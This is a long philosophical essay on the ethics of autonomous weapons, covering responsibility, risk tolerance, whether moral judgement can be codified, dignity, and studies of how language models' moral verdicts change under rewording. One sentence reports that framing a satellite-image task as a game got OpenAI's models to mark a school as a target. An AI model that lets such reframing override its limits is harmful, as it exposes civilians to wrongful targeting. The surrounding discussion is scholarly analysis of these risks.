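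They begin with an analogy to engineering. The "tolerance level" of a system is how reliable it has to be, given the harm its failure would cause and who would suffer it. Engineers don't have to build a bridge that can survive the worst flood in 300 years, and if such a flood destroys it, there may be nobody to blame for the deaths. Similarly, it might be permissible to use a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 fighters. In that case, the army would infringe those civilians' rights without violating them.

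An obvious objection is that civilians have not agreed to this. Autonomous weapons protect one country's soldiers by exposing another country's civilians to a new risk, from which those civilians seem to gain nothing. Simpson and Müller sharpen this objection with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people face a risk of death. They add policies G and H to Lenman's E and F.

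| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would have been if nobody had acted. Lenman argues that precautions must aim at the safety of each person affected, which rules F out. The objection is that autonomous weapons are like F.

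Simpson and Müller reply that autonomous weapons could be like G. They think the risk to civilians should be compared with the risk they would face from an army of human soldiers. If autonomous weapons reduce that risk, the civilians benefit, much as villagers in a flood-prone valley benefit from a dam that has a small chance of collapsing. The soldiers benefit more, because they face no risk. Policy H would be fairer, but there is no way to share the soldiers' safety with the civilians.

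They conclude that autonomous weapons must pose less risk to civilians than human soldiers would, and as little risk as technology allows. They think some weapons could meet both conditions, such as a system that attacks only tanks and artillery crossing a border. They don't claim that these conditions are sufficient.

The first condition needs tightening, because the average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose human soldiers would expose each of 100,000 civilians to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, for an expected toll of 100. Autonomous weapons reduce the risk to 1 in 2,000 for 95,000 of them, but raise it to 1 in 200 for 5,000 displaced people, who look suspicious because they often change phones. The expected toll falls to about 73, but the displaced people become five times as likely to die. For them, the change is policy F. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, an army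 would have to show that the risk fell for each such group.

Their comparison also assumes that the war would happen anyway. They admit that weapons which protect a country's soldiers might make it more willing to go to war. Civilians who would otherwise have been at peace would then face more risk, however well the weapons selected targets.

Simpson and Müller want governments to set the tolerance level, then test and license weapons as they do medicines. But *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that reliability always depends on the task and the user, so a licence would have to specify both.

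### Who is responsible for the deaths?

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes the argument that Simpson and Müller most want to answer. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The bombing is not a targeting error, because the aircraft has detected the surrender. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when an AI does it.

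Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be responsible for what the weapon does. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limitations, and if it learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control what it does. The commander ordered the mission but didn't choose the target. The machine can't be responsible unless people can punish it, which Sparrow thinks would require it to suffer in a way that people could find morally compelling. A machine like that would matter morally as much as a soldier does, so there would be no point in sending it to die in a soldier's place.

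Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. Otherwise, we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their relatives can't find out who killed them and why. Accidents sometimes leave no one responsible, but he thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that routinely does so. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but aren't mature enough to be fully responsible for them.

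He means more by autonomy than selecting a target without approval. His argument concerns machines that form and revise their own aims, so it doesn't apply to a drone that only matches images to a fixed list of objects. He accepts that the weapons of the time were more like artillery, whose users are responsible when a shell goes astray.

Simpson and Müller reject the comparison with children. Joseph Kony is responsible for killings by the children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed, because it is at least negligent to give weapons to someone unfit to use them. Commanders who deployed an unfit machine would likewise be responsible for its killings. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly argues that the military chain of command can divide responsibility among the people involved. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*,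 goes further and claims that these weapons would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes.

The appeal to negligence works only if deploying the weapon was negligent. If the weapon met a proper tolerance level and its commander used it as intended, nobody was negligent, though some civilians may still die. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame for those deaths, but add that someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company might when a properly tested medicine harms a patient. Armies have been slow to pay such compensation. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon had authority to spend $3 million a year on payments for civilian harm but paid nothing in one year.

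It is fair to ask an officer who launches a weapon with a known error rate to justify accepting that rate, but much less fair to punish him for one mistake as though he had chosen the victim. Sparrow thinks the victim is owed someone who can be held responsible for that death. Simpson and Müller think it can be enough that the risk was as low as possible and fairly shared.

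## Can moral judgement be written as rules or learned from examples?

Each repair to the calculation needed someone to decide in advance which killings were wrong, then enter the answer as a weight, a limit or a penalty. A 5% limit is a single number, but a weapon would need far more instructions to handle surrender, human shields, coerced children and false markings. Some philosophers think nobody could ever finish writing them.

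John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no set of rules could capture a good person's understanding of how to act. He wrote that however subtle the rules were, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong" (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, *Should we stop killer robots?*, 2015).

Suppose a weapon's first rule is to spare anyone who raises both hands. Enemy fighters learn this and raise their hands to get close enough to throw grenades, so the weapon's makers add an exception for people with a weapon within reach. But the exception also removes protection from a man who drops his rifle at his feet and raises his hands. The makers change the rule to protect people who step away from their weapons, but the next man has a broken leg and can't step away. On McDowell's view, a good soldier sees that the broken leg is what matters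 here and spares the man, without needing a longer list of rules that tells him to look for one.

### A person running towards troops

Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all. His main argument is that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against an act in another.

If a man holding a grenade is running towards a group of soldiers, his running is a reason to shoot, because it leaves them less time to react. If the runner is a villager fleeing shellfire, or an enemy conscript trying to surrender before his own officers can shoot him, the running is a reason to hold fire and let the person through. If the runner is a boy chasing a football, the running has no moral importance. A system that gave "running towards troops" a fixed weight would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

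Someone who believes in moral principles can reply that running is only evidence of what matters morally, which is whether the person is attacking. On this view, an unjustified attack always counts in favour of using force. This may be right, although the dispute about child soldiers suggests that even attacking may not make everyone liable in the same way. But the reply doesn't help a weapon designer much, because sensors detect running and someone still has to say when running amounts to an attack.

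Dancy's point also does not show by itself that rules are impossible. A rule can say that running counts towards firing only when the person is armed and is not surrendering, and software handles such conditions easily. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 combinations, and a committee could in theory assign an answer to each. A particularist who thinks rules are impossible must also claim that the list of relevant features never ends. The broken leg illustrates this claim better than the running does, because the committee's table would be no help in that case if none of its 20 features recorded whether the man could walk.

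### From uncodifiability to weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser apply these ideas to weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They wanted an objection that better technology couldn't remove. Their first argument, which is separate from the one about acting for moral reasons, runs roughly as follows:

1. Acting rightly in war requires moral judgement.
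2. Moral judgement cannot be codified.
3. Machines can only follow codes.
4. So autonomous weapons cannot act rightly in war.

They don't commit to an account of what judgement consists of. It might need consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to revise principles in light of particular cases and vice versa. They think a programmed machine could have none of these.

A critic of the first premise can accept that war requires judgement but deny that the weapon has to exercise it. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) gives the example of Harpy, a munition that circles over a limited area looking for enemy radars. People set the goals of such machines, and on this view, morality and legality belong to the whole system, including its commanders. This is convincing for Harpy, because an officer can judge beforehand that the radars in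 an area are legitimate targets. It is less convincing for a weapon that targets people, since the officer can't judge a surrender that happens after the launch.

Another reply is that good results matter more than good judgement. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier who understands his moral reasons but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon that lacks this understanding but picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that machines might make fewer factual errors and carry out decisions more reliably, and concede that this reply has some force.

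The second premise has support well beyond particularism. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that nobody could devise rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. W. D. Ross, who believed in several basic duties, thought that when they conflict, people can only study the situation until they form an opinion about which duty carries the most weight. Both believed in principles but thought that applying them takes judgement.

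However, a weapon may need only a set of conditions under which firing is permissible, not a complete moral code. It can hold fire the rest of the time. A rule that allows attacks only on warships that have just launched missiles will miss many legitimate targets, but will seldom permit a wrongful killing. Restrictive rules like this one have fewer exceptions than permissive ones, though McDowell could still point out that the crew might have surrendered since the launch.

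### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known attempt to write the rules down. His book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) describes an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The robot's ordinary software proposes an action. If the action involves lethal force, the governor checks it before the robot can fire.

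The governor takes in sensor data, the robot's position and movement, and information about the mission, including the area where commanders have authorised attacks. It turns these into statements such as "the target is inside the authorised area" or "there is a cemetery nearby". It then checks the statements against prohibitions, which come mainly from the laws of war, and obligations, which come from orders and rules of engagement. The robot starts without permission to fire, and gains it only if the attack would break no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it.

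The governor then estimates the damage from different weapons and aiming points. It searches for a combination that would hit the target without causing more civilian harm than the target's military importance justifies. If it finds none, the robot holds fire.

In one simulation, based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, a drone finds Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocks an attack because cemeteries are protected. Arkin wanted this restraint, which doesn't depend on the target's value, so the governor avoids the main fault of a maximiser that puts no cap on gains.

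But the governor needs accurate information about whether the place is a cemetery, whether the men are fighters or mourners, whether anyone is surrendering, which civilians are nearby, and how important the target is. If any of this information is false, the governor will apply its rules correctly to the wrong facts. A prohibition on attacking schools would not have saved the school in Minab if the governor had relied on the outdated record in the US targeting database.

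A less well-known project tried to calculate the moral seriousness of an attack. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, describe the "Metric of Evil", which the US Army funded to help commanders compare two courses of action. Researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville listed 27 kinds of harm, from civilian deaths to broken national promises, and adjusted the weights to match experts' verdicts on historical events. The formula for the evil of an action is:

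*E* = Σ *n*ᴰ × *m*ꟳ × *w*

For each kind of harm, *n* is the amount, *m* measures how far the attackers intended it, and *w* is its weight. *D* and *F* are fixed exponents. When *D* is 0.85, each extra death adds a little less than the one before, so 100 deaths count about 50 times as much as one.

In the main set of weights, a civilian's death has a weight of 30%, leaving a civilian without essential facilities 8%, a broken national promise 4% and a friendly soldier's death 2%. If the harms are equally intended, cutting off five people from essential facilities is therefore worse than killing one, and breaking a promise is slightly worse than losing two soldiers. Few commanders would endorse these as general truths. The researchers also assumed, contrary to Dancy, that the weights stay the same in every context, but a promise to evacuate a town matters much more than a promise to attend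 a ceremony.

The metric could still be useful. Reed and Jones cite research by the psychologist Robyn Dawes in which simple formulae, even with randomly chosen weights, did better than human judges if someone had chosen suitable inputs. People often notice what matters but combine it badly. A commander who forgot about refugees would benefit from a program that prompted for information about them. Reed and Jones intend the equation to reproduce people's verdicts and don't claim that it represents how people reason.

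### MacIntosh's case for following rules

*Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (MacIntosh, 2016) argues, against critics, that much of moral and legal life consists of trying to make ourselves follow rules. We often fail because we are biased, tired, angry or weak-willed. On this view, a machine could follow the same rules without these failings. Its programmers could work without the pressure of battle, and people with different interests could check their work.

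MacIntosh gives the example of a government that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons to take revenge on the losers. Autonomous weapons programmed to win the war and then stop might spare more lives and interrupt the cycle of revenge. He also points out that nobody has to master all of morality. Police officers, judges and legislators each do part of the work, so a machine needs only enough moral competence for its own task.

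He imagines a program called "WebGeneral" that asks platoon leaders about the importance of a target and the risks to soldiers and civilians, then authorises or refuses the mission. He thinks this would be easier to build than a robot soldier, because recognising objects is harder for machines than applying rules. That fits the problem with Arkin's governor, but the answers to WebGeneral's questions are themselves partly judgements, and a platoon leader who rates a target as highly important has already made much of the moral decision.

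MacIntosh accepts that law may be a continuing argument about what the rules mean and when they apply, rather than a set of unambiguous rules. He calls this the deliberation conception. He argues that even then, a machine could pick one of the plausible interpretations at random and assemble a justification from statutes and past cases. If nobody knew how the machine had reached its verdict, the verdict might seem perfectly acceptable, because human law is no more precise.

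Suppose a farmer drives food to fighters, and lawyers have plausible arguments both for and against counting this as direct participation in hostilities. If a machine chose between the two readings at random, he would have an even chance of being classed as a lawful target. A random choice might be good enough for parking fines. But if doubt is a reason to spare people, the machine should always choose the reading that protects him.

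MacIntosh also admits that understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, so a machine that always obeyed would not fully understand it. He is optimistic that machines could learn this, partly because he thinks the main moral theories mostly agree about right conduct. They do agree about most ordinary conduct, but Walzer and McMahan disagree about whether soldiers who resist an unjust invasion may be killed.

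### Learning without a list

The third premise of the argument, that machines can only follow codes, looks weaker now than it did in 2015. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, still holds that the restrictions of their coding prevent autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents. But developers train a system by showing it many examples with the desired answers and adjusting its internal numbers, of which there may be billions, until its outputs match, rather than by writing its judgements as a list of rules. If the system can learn from enough varied examples that people who can't move are still able to surrender, nobody has to think of a rule about broken legs. Both Philosophical Disquisitions and MacIntosh suggest this approach, and MacIntosh compares it to copying our "unsystematised moral reflexes".

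Defenders of the argument who reply that a trained network is still a program, and so still a code, are using "code" in two senses. McDowell denied that anyone could state a moral outlook as principles to apply mechanically. A trained network depends on billions of numbers that are not principles in that sense, so his argument gives no reason to think it must fail. If "code" means any program at all, the second premise needs a new defence. The argument therefore doesn't prove that machines can't judge, although its conclusion could still be true.

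Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, offer a different reason to accept it. They argue that practical wisdom, in Aristotle's sense, is based neither on rules nor on generalisations. If so, a machine that generalises from examples hasn't acquired it, however many it was trained on. *Why machines cannot be moral* adds that moral dilemmas are problems for particular people, and that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. This is plausible when someone is deciding whether to leave a marriage, but less so in the case of the man with the broken leg, whose right to be spared shouldn't depend on the life of whoever is aiming at him.

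A system without practical wisdom might still give the same verdicts as someone who has it. Whether it does is something researchers can test.

### How well do language models agree with people?

Most of the evidence comes from language models, because researchers can ask them about thousands of situations and compare their answers with people's. None of the studies below tested a weapon, and most used models that developers have since replaced.

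Language models and people agree very closely on familiar moral cases. In a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and human participants rated 464 moral scenarios, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later research which found that people may rate models' moral advice at least as highly as that of professional ethicists. It also notes that models' concrete judgements often don't match the abstract principles they endorse.

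The scenarios in the 2023 study came from published psychology papers, so the model might have been repeating verdicts on similar sentences in its training data. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing a few words in each of 30 of those scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. The researchers had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

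| Action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Set traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| Executed a squad of surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 | −4.00 |
| Laid off a squad of surrendering enemy troops | 0.04 | −3.61 |

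The correlation between people's ratings and each model's was at least 0.97 on the original sentences, but fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered versions. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points when the words changed, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42. Some altered sentences, such as the one about laying off surrendering troops, are so odd that it is hard to say what a good answer would be. The prisoner example is much clearer, and the model's rating still didn't reflect the word that mattered. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, so today's best models may do much better.

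McDowell's argument gives reason to expect this kind of failure, since one unusual detail changes the right answer. But models don't fail every test of exceptions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of cases in which breaking a rule may be acceptable. Prompting models to reason step by step helped them predict what people would say about these cases. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites other work showing that models match people's preferences in fairly clear cases but show uncertainty or exaggerated biases in complex ones.

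### The same dilemma in other words

A moral verdict should stay the same when a case is reworded without changing its facts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. It asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, and allowed them to decline to give a verdict.

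| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None, same question asked again | 8.3% |
| Irrelevant detail added, removed or altered | 7.5% |
| Story told from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |

Small edits to the story therefore changed verdicts no more often than asking again did. Retelling it in the third person, or in a first-person style without the forum's jargon, changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Changing the instructions, without adding information about what anyone had done, also changed about a quarter. Models designed to reason at length were not much more consistent, changing 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

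A weapon's designers could make its verdicts more consistent by always using the same format. But a man's life would still depend on their choice of format if asking for the explanation first would have reversed the verdict on him. Wording also changed the results in earlier tests on satellite images, where describing the task as a game got OpenAI's models to mark a school.

Verdicts changed mostly in cases without a clear culprit. Changes to the story altered about 9% of verdicts that blamed the other party, but 54% of those that blamed no one. The dilemmas were also domestic ones, such as whether a man should question his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea. Verdicts on shooting prisoners would probably be much more stable, but verdicts on whether a child's attack justifies killing the child might not be.

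### What agreement can show

High agreement shows that a model has learned something about how people judge the kinds of case in the test, but not what the model is responding to. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) points out that a component that affects a model's moral verdicts might respond to moral content, to norms of any kind, including etiquette, or only to a word such as "wrong". It sets out controls to separate these explanations in 14 models. A model that relied on the word could do well on ordinary questions but fail when a report described a massacre in neutral military language.

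A model can also score well overall while failing where judgement matters most. Suppose a test has 950 easy cases and 50 hard ones. A model that gets every easy case right and has an even chance of guessing each hard one correctly will score about 97.5%.

A model can also agree with people and still be wrong. Schröder and colleagues' participants rated executing surrendering troops −2.49 on average, slightly less bad than eating pizza off a corpse, at −2.82. GPT-4o-mini rated both acts −4. Executing people who are surrendering is a war crime, so on that item the model's rating was closer to the law than the participants' was. The participants also disagreed with one another more about the execution than about the pizza. A weapon trained to match their average ratings would learn to treat the execution as slightly less wrong than eating the pizza.

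The survey of agentic models describes a related problem with Delphi, a system trained on many human moral judgements. Critics objected that the judgements came from a narrow range of people, and that Delphi's makers presented it as a future source of moral judgement when it could only reflect what those people thought.

Learning from examples is even harder for lethal choices because few of them have agreed answers. Some answers are clear enough, such as not shooting prisoners or the wounded, and a system could learn these from examples. But to teach a system when to fire on an abducted 11-year-old, a developer would need a correct answer for each example, and McMahan and Sutherland don't agree on one. A system trained on soldiers' past decisions would learn what soldiers did, including their mistakes. Investigations could correct some of the mistakes, but armies investigate few strikes,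 and an investigator can establish that a bystander died without settling whether the death was excessive.

Developers could ask a panel of officers, lawyers and philosophers instead. If the panel split 60 to 40, training the system on the majority view would hide the disagreement. Language models may exaggerate majority views even without such training. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes tests based on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a driverless car should spare. Larger models broadly shared people's preferences but applied them almost without exception where people were divided.

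It would be better to keep the disagreement and treat it as a reason to hold fire. A system could put the same case to a model many times and refuse to attack unless the answers matched. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that if a model's verdict varied when they repeated the question, it was also more likely to change when they altered the story. But repetition alone would miss many unstable verdicts. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times running in 96% of cases, yet changed 39% of its verdicts when its instructions moved to the system message. So the system would also have to vary the wording and format.

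Even that would catch only errors that vary between trials. GPT-4o-mini approved of freeing rightfully convicted prisoners in ten separate trials, with almost the same rating each time.

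## Does it matter that a machine does not act for moral reasons?

If engineers corrected all these errors and built a weapon that matched a perfect soldier, it would fire exactly when she would have fired. Rewording a question would never change its answer. Nobody could object that it makes mistakes, but some philosophers think it would still be wrong to let it kill people.

A weapon could behave very well without understanding morality. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, divide soldiers' errors into three types. A soldier who takes a camera for a gun makes an empirical mistake. One who knows the facts but gives them the wrong weight makes a moral mistake, and one who reacts too slowly or misses makes a practical mistake. A machine that made far fewer empirical and practical mistakes could obey the laws of war at least as well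 as people do, even if it couldn't make moral judgements.

### Killing for the right reasons

After their argument about codes, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make a second argument, about motives. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to them, they would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons made moral decisions as good as ours.

In one of their examples, a racist longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. When an army made up mostly of such people invades his country, he enlists. He kills only enemy soldiers and never breaks the laws of war, but he kills each of them out of hatred. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think there is something wrong with these killings, even though they are lawful and serve a just cause. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

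1. Those who kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires.
3. Machines have no such states.
4. So there is a serious moral objection to letting machines choose whom to kill.

Unlike the racist, who has the wrong reasons, a machine has no reasons at all, so Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also compare it to a sociopath who does his job but doesn't care about moral reasons. They think recruiting many such men as a matter of policy would be much worse than failing to screen out a few. They accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection.

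According to this argument, a killer owes it to someone to act from a good motive, but it isn't clear to whom. Skerker and colleagues trace the concern with motives partly to Christian thinkers such as Augustine, who cared about the state of the soldier's will. That concern seems to be at least as much about the soldier as about the person he kills.

The example of the racist is also less decisive than it looks. If he were about to shoot an enemy who was about to kill his comrade, nobody would think they should stop him. This suggests that the act is permissible and that his hatred reflects only on his character. We might still refuse to enlist him, but mainly because we would expect him to murder a prisoner eventually. The example rules this out by stipulation, but we may react to him as if it did not.

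Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped devise the argument, admit that it "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) concludes that such a machine is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons. It argues that, as far as reasons are concerned, only an idealised picture of troops could justify preferring them.

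Whether it matters that a machine does not act for moral reasons depends on how good and bad motives compare. Suppose troops act for good reasons 90% of the time and for bad ones 10% of the time, while a machine's lack of reasons counts as zero. The machine then does better only if a bad motive is more than nine times as bad as a good motive is good. But if good motives avoid a wrong without adding anything good, the machine does better if any soldier acts from a bad one. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that having no reasons is a failing and shouldn't count as zero.

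### Respect

Sparrow makes an argument from respect that is separate from his argument about responsibility. He bases it on Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), which argues that whatever we intentionally do to someone, even in war, we must direct at them as a person. Sparrow infers that an attacker owes each target an "interpersonal relationship", which means acknowledging what about them makes them a legitimate target. If a machine makes the choice, he argues, then in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

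Sparrow sees a difficulty with this. An officer who fires a missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know whom she will kill. If she can still have the right relationship with them, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon, provided the weapon is only a tool.

Sparrow therefore also appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is wrong, even though it causes the dead man no pain, because it expresses contempt for his humanity, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow cites a survey that found high public hostility to robots that kill. He argues that if most people understand sending a robot to kill someone as disrespectful, then it is disrespectful.

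Jenkins and Purves, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), call Sparrow's distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". Skerker and colleagues add that the weapons people usually regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause unnecessary suffering, which a bullet fired by a robot need not do. They also read Nagel differently, as holding that attackers respect a man if they target him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, rather than for his ethnicity or location. A sufficiently discriminating machine could meet that condition.

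In a rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow points out that an army can use even anti-personnel mines discriminately, by defending a base with a marked and fenced minefield that civilians can't enter. So if some weapons are evil in themselves, the reason can't simply be that they are impossible to use discriminately.

The appeal to convention has some force, but it makes the wrongness of using autonomous weapons depend on public opinion. If people got used to these weapons, as they have to missiles, using one would stop being disrespectful. An army also loses almost nothing by leaving a corpse alone, while giving up a more accurate weapon could lead to many deaths.

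### Dignity

Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that people should never be treated like objects. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote his complaint that the targets of an autonomous weapon have "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". On this view, attackers owe their targets at least the possibility that someone will take pity on them.

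Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded a campaign group on robot weapons, thinks attackers owe people a considered human decision before killing them. He compares this to due process in court, which he describes as a right to question the rules and appeal to human understanding. He argues that a machine should not make the decision by itself, however well it performs.

Asaro's demand for careful deliberation is different from a demand that targets be able to appeal. An officer who deliberates carefully before ordering an ambush meets the first demand, but the men who walk into it have no chance to appeal to anyone. The comparison with courts is also imperfect, because soldiers don't have to hear a man's case before they shoot him.

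One of MacIntosh's several replies in *Fire and Forget* (2021) is that you would surely switch on an automatic sentry gun if it were your only defence against Islamic State fighters about to overrun your village. The example shows that other things can outweigh dignity, which MacIntosh calls "a luxury", but not that the fighters' deaths would involve no indignity.

MacIntosh uses his other cases to question whether death by machine is undignified at all. Someone facing slow beheading by a captor might prefer a quick death from a machine. He thinks it could be an additional harm to be killed by a person who could take pity on you and won't, whereas a machine is more like a natural disaster. He admits that in other cases people might prefer a human. A dying man, for example, might want a loving spouse to end his life rather than a euthanasia machine. People evidently differ about which death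 would be more bearable, so it is hard to base a general right on their preferences.

MacIntosh also asks why anyone who would accept water dropped by a drone if they were dying of thirst should object to a machine that harms people. But someone who kills you, unlike someone who gives you water, owes you a justification.

### A contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues think these objections all have the same source. They start from the orthodox view that soldiers on both sides may attack each other, and explain it by what they call the martial contract. People have a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, so a foreign police officer who follows proper rules does not wrong a tourist by giving her orders. Similarly, people who volunteer as soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and gain permission to attack them.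 Nobody signs this contract, but Skerker and colleagues think we can treat soldiers as if they had agreed to it.

Soldiers give up this right only to those who can have duties. A duty-bearer must do more than follow rules: it must be able to tell moral rules from the rules of a game, and must appreciate what a life means to the person living it. Skerker and colleagues think people learn this by caring about their own projects and knowing that they will die, and don't see how a machine could learn it.

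They also argue that an officer can't pass his permission to attack enemy soldiers on to a machine, just as an accountant who is allowed to see a client's financial papers may not send them to another firm. In their view, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs every enemy soldier it attacks, however accurate it is. He owes them an attacker who can understand the gravity of killing them.

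This avoids the problem with motives, because a soldier needs only the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not he uses it. Most soldiers who kill in anger still have that capacity, but Skerker and colleagues accept that sadistic sociopaths lack it. On this view, a sociopath who follows every rule still wrongs the enemy soldier he shoots, though a comrade with the capacity could have fired the same shot without wronging him.

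The accountant example also suggests a reply. A client can agree beforehand that her accountant may send her papers to another firm or run them through a computer program. Whether the accountant may do so depends on the terms of their agreement, not on whether the program can have duties. Soldiers might likewise accept terms that let enemy officers use autonomous weapons, especially if the weapons would kill fewer of them. Skerker and colleagues defend the existing rules partly on the grounds that they benefit soldiers on both sides, so they would have to explain why soldiers would reject these terms.

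The contract may not cover everyone, either. Skerker and colleagues discuss only volunteers, not conscripts. If McMahan is right, a soldier who defends his village against an unjust invasion has not given up his right not to be attacked, so the invaders wrong him by attacking, whether with people or machines. A soldier who is responsible for an unjust attack is liable to attack because of what he has done, and it is hard to see why it should matter who or what stops him.

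Skerker and colleagues mainly want to explain why many people find killing by robot grotesque, and they don't try to prove that the orthodox view is correct. One of the three admits that he doesn't find being killed by a robot worse than being killed by a terrorist.

### Cold violence

Supporters of autonomous weapons often point out that machines don't feel rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst violence in history was systematic and dispassionate. In Nazi camps, prisoners wore coloured triangles that showed how they had been classified. In Vietnam, US commanders measured success by counting bodies, and many troops regarded anyone in loose black clothing as a potential enemy. An American intelligence source said that analysts in the US drone programme came to think of the person they were tracking as just a "selector".

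Renic and Schwarz argue that sorting people into categories and then optimising their elimination weakens restraint, though they don't claim that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who argued that people lose their inhibitions against violence when an authority approves it, when it becomes routine, and when they stop seeing the victims as human.

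They think people deserve to be free from attack by systems that can't properly weigh their moral worth. They also worry that soldiers who use such systems may lose the ability to judge for themselves. MacIntosh, by contrast, would rather have a machine carry out a necessary killing than leave a person traumatised, or so hardened that they find it easier to do evil later.

The history is good evidence that bureaucratic systems can make killing easier. But people did the killing in all these cases, so it doesn't show that taking a person out of the last step would make things worse. The history also counts against some decision-support systems, since the officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets was already part of a bureaucratic system of this kind.

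Renic and Schwarz predict that systematic killing leads to more wrongful deaths, but a perfect machine would by definition cause none. They also object to the process itself, because the machine has no conception of the target as a person. That objection would apply even to a perfect machine, but it also raises the question of how far the use of older weapons involves seeing the target as a person.

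### Mines, artillery and a panicking conscript

Familiar ways of killing also fail to provide much of what these arguments demand.

| What the attacker supposedly owes | Landmine | Artillery fired at coordinates | Conscript firing in panic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A killing done for the right reasons | Only if whoever laid it had them | Only if the officer had them | Probably not |
| Acknowledgement of the target as a person | Only from whoever laid it | Only from an officer who can't see the target | Perhaps not at that moment |
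| A chance to appeal for pity | No | No | Yes, but it may fail |
| A killer who can have duties | Yes, whoever laid it | Yes | Yes |
| A judgement about this individual | No | No | Sometimes |

The argument about artillery also applies to long-range missiles. Skerker and colleagues say a missile officer on a submarine can grapple with the weight of what he is doing, because he knows the people he is about to kill value their lives as he values his. But an officer who launches an autonomous weapon can do the same.

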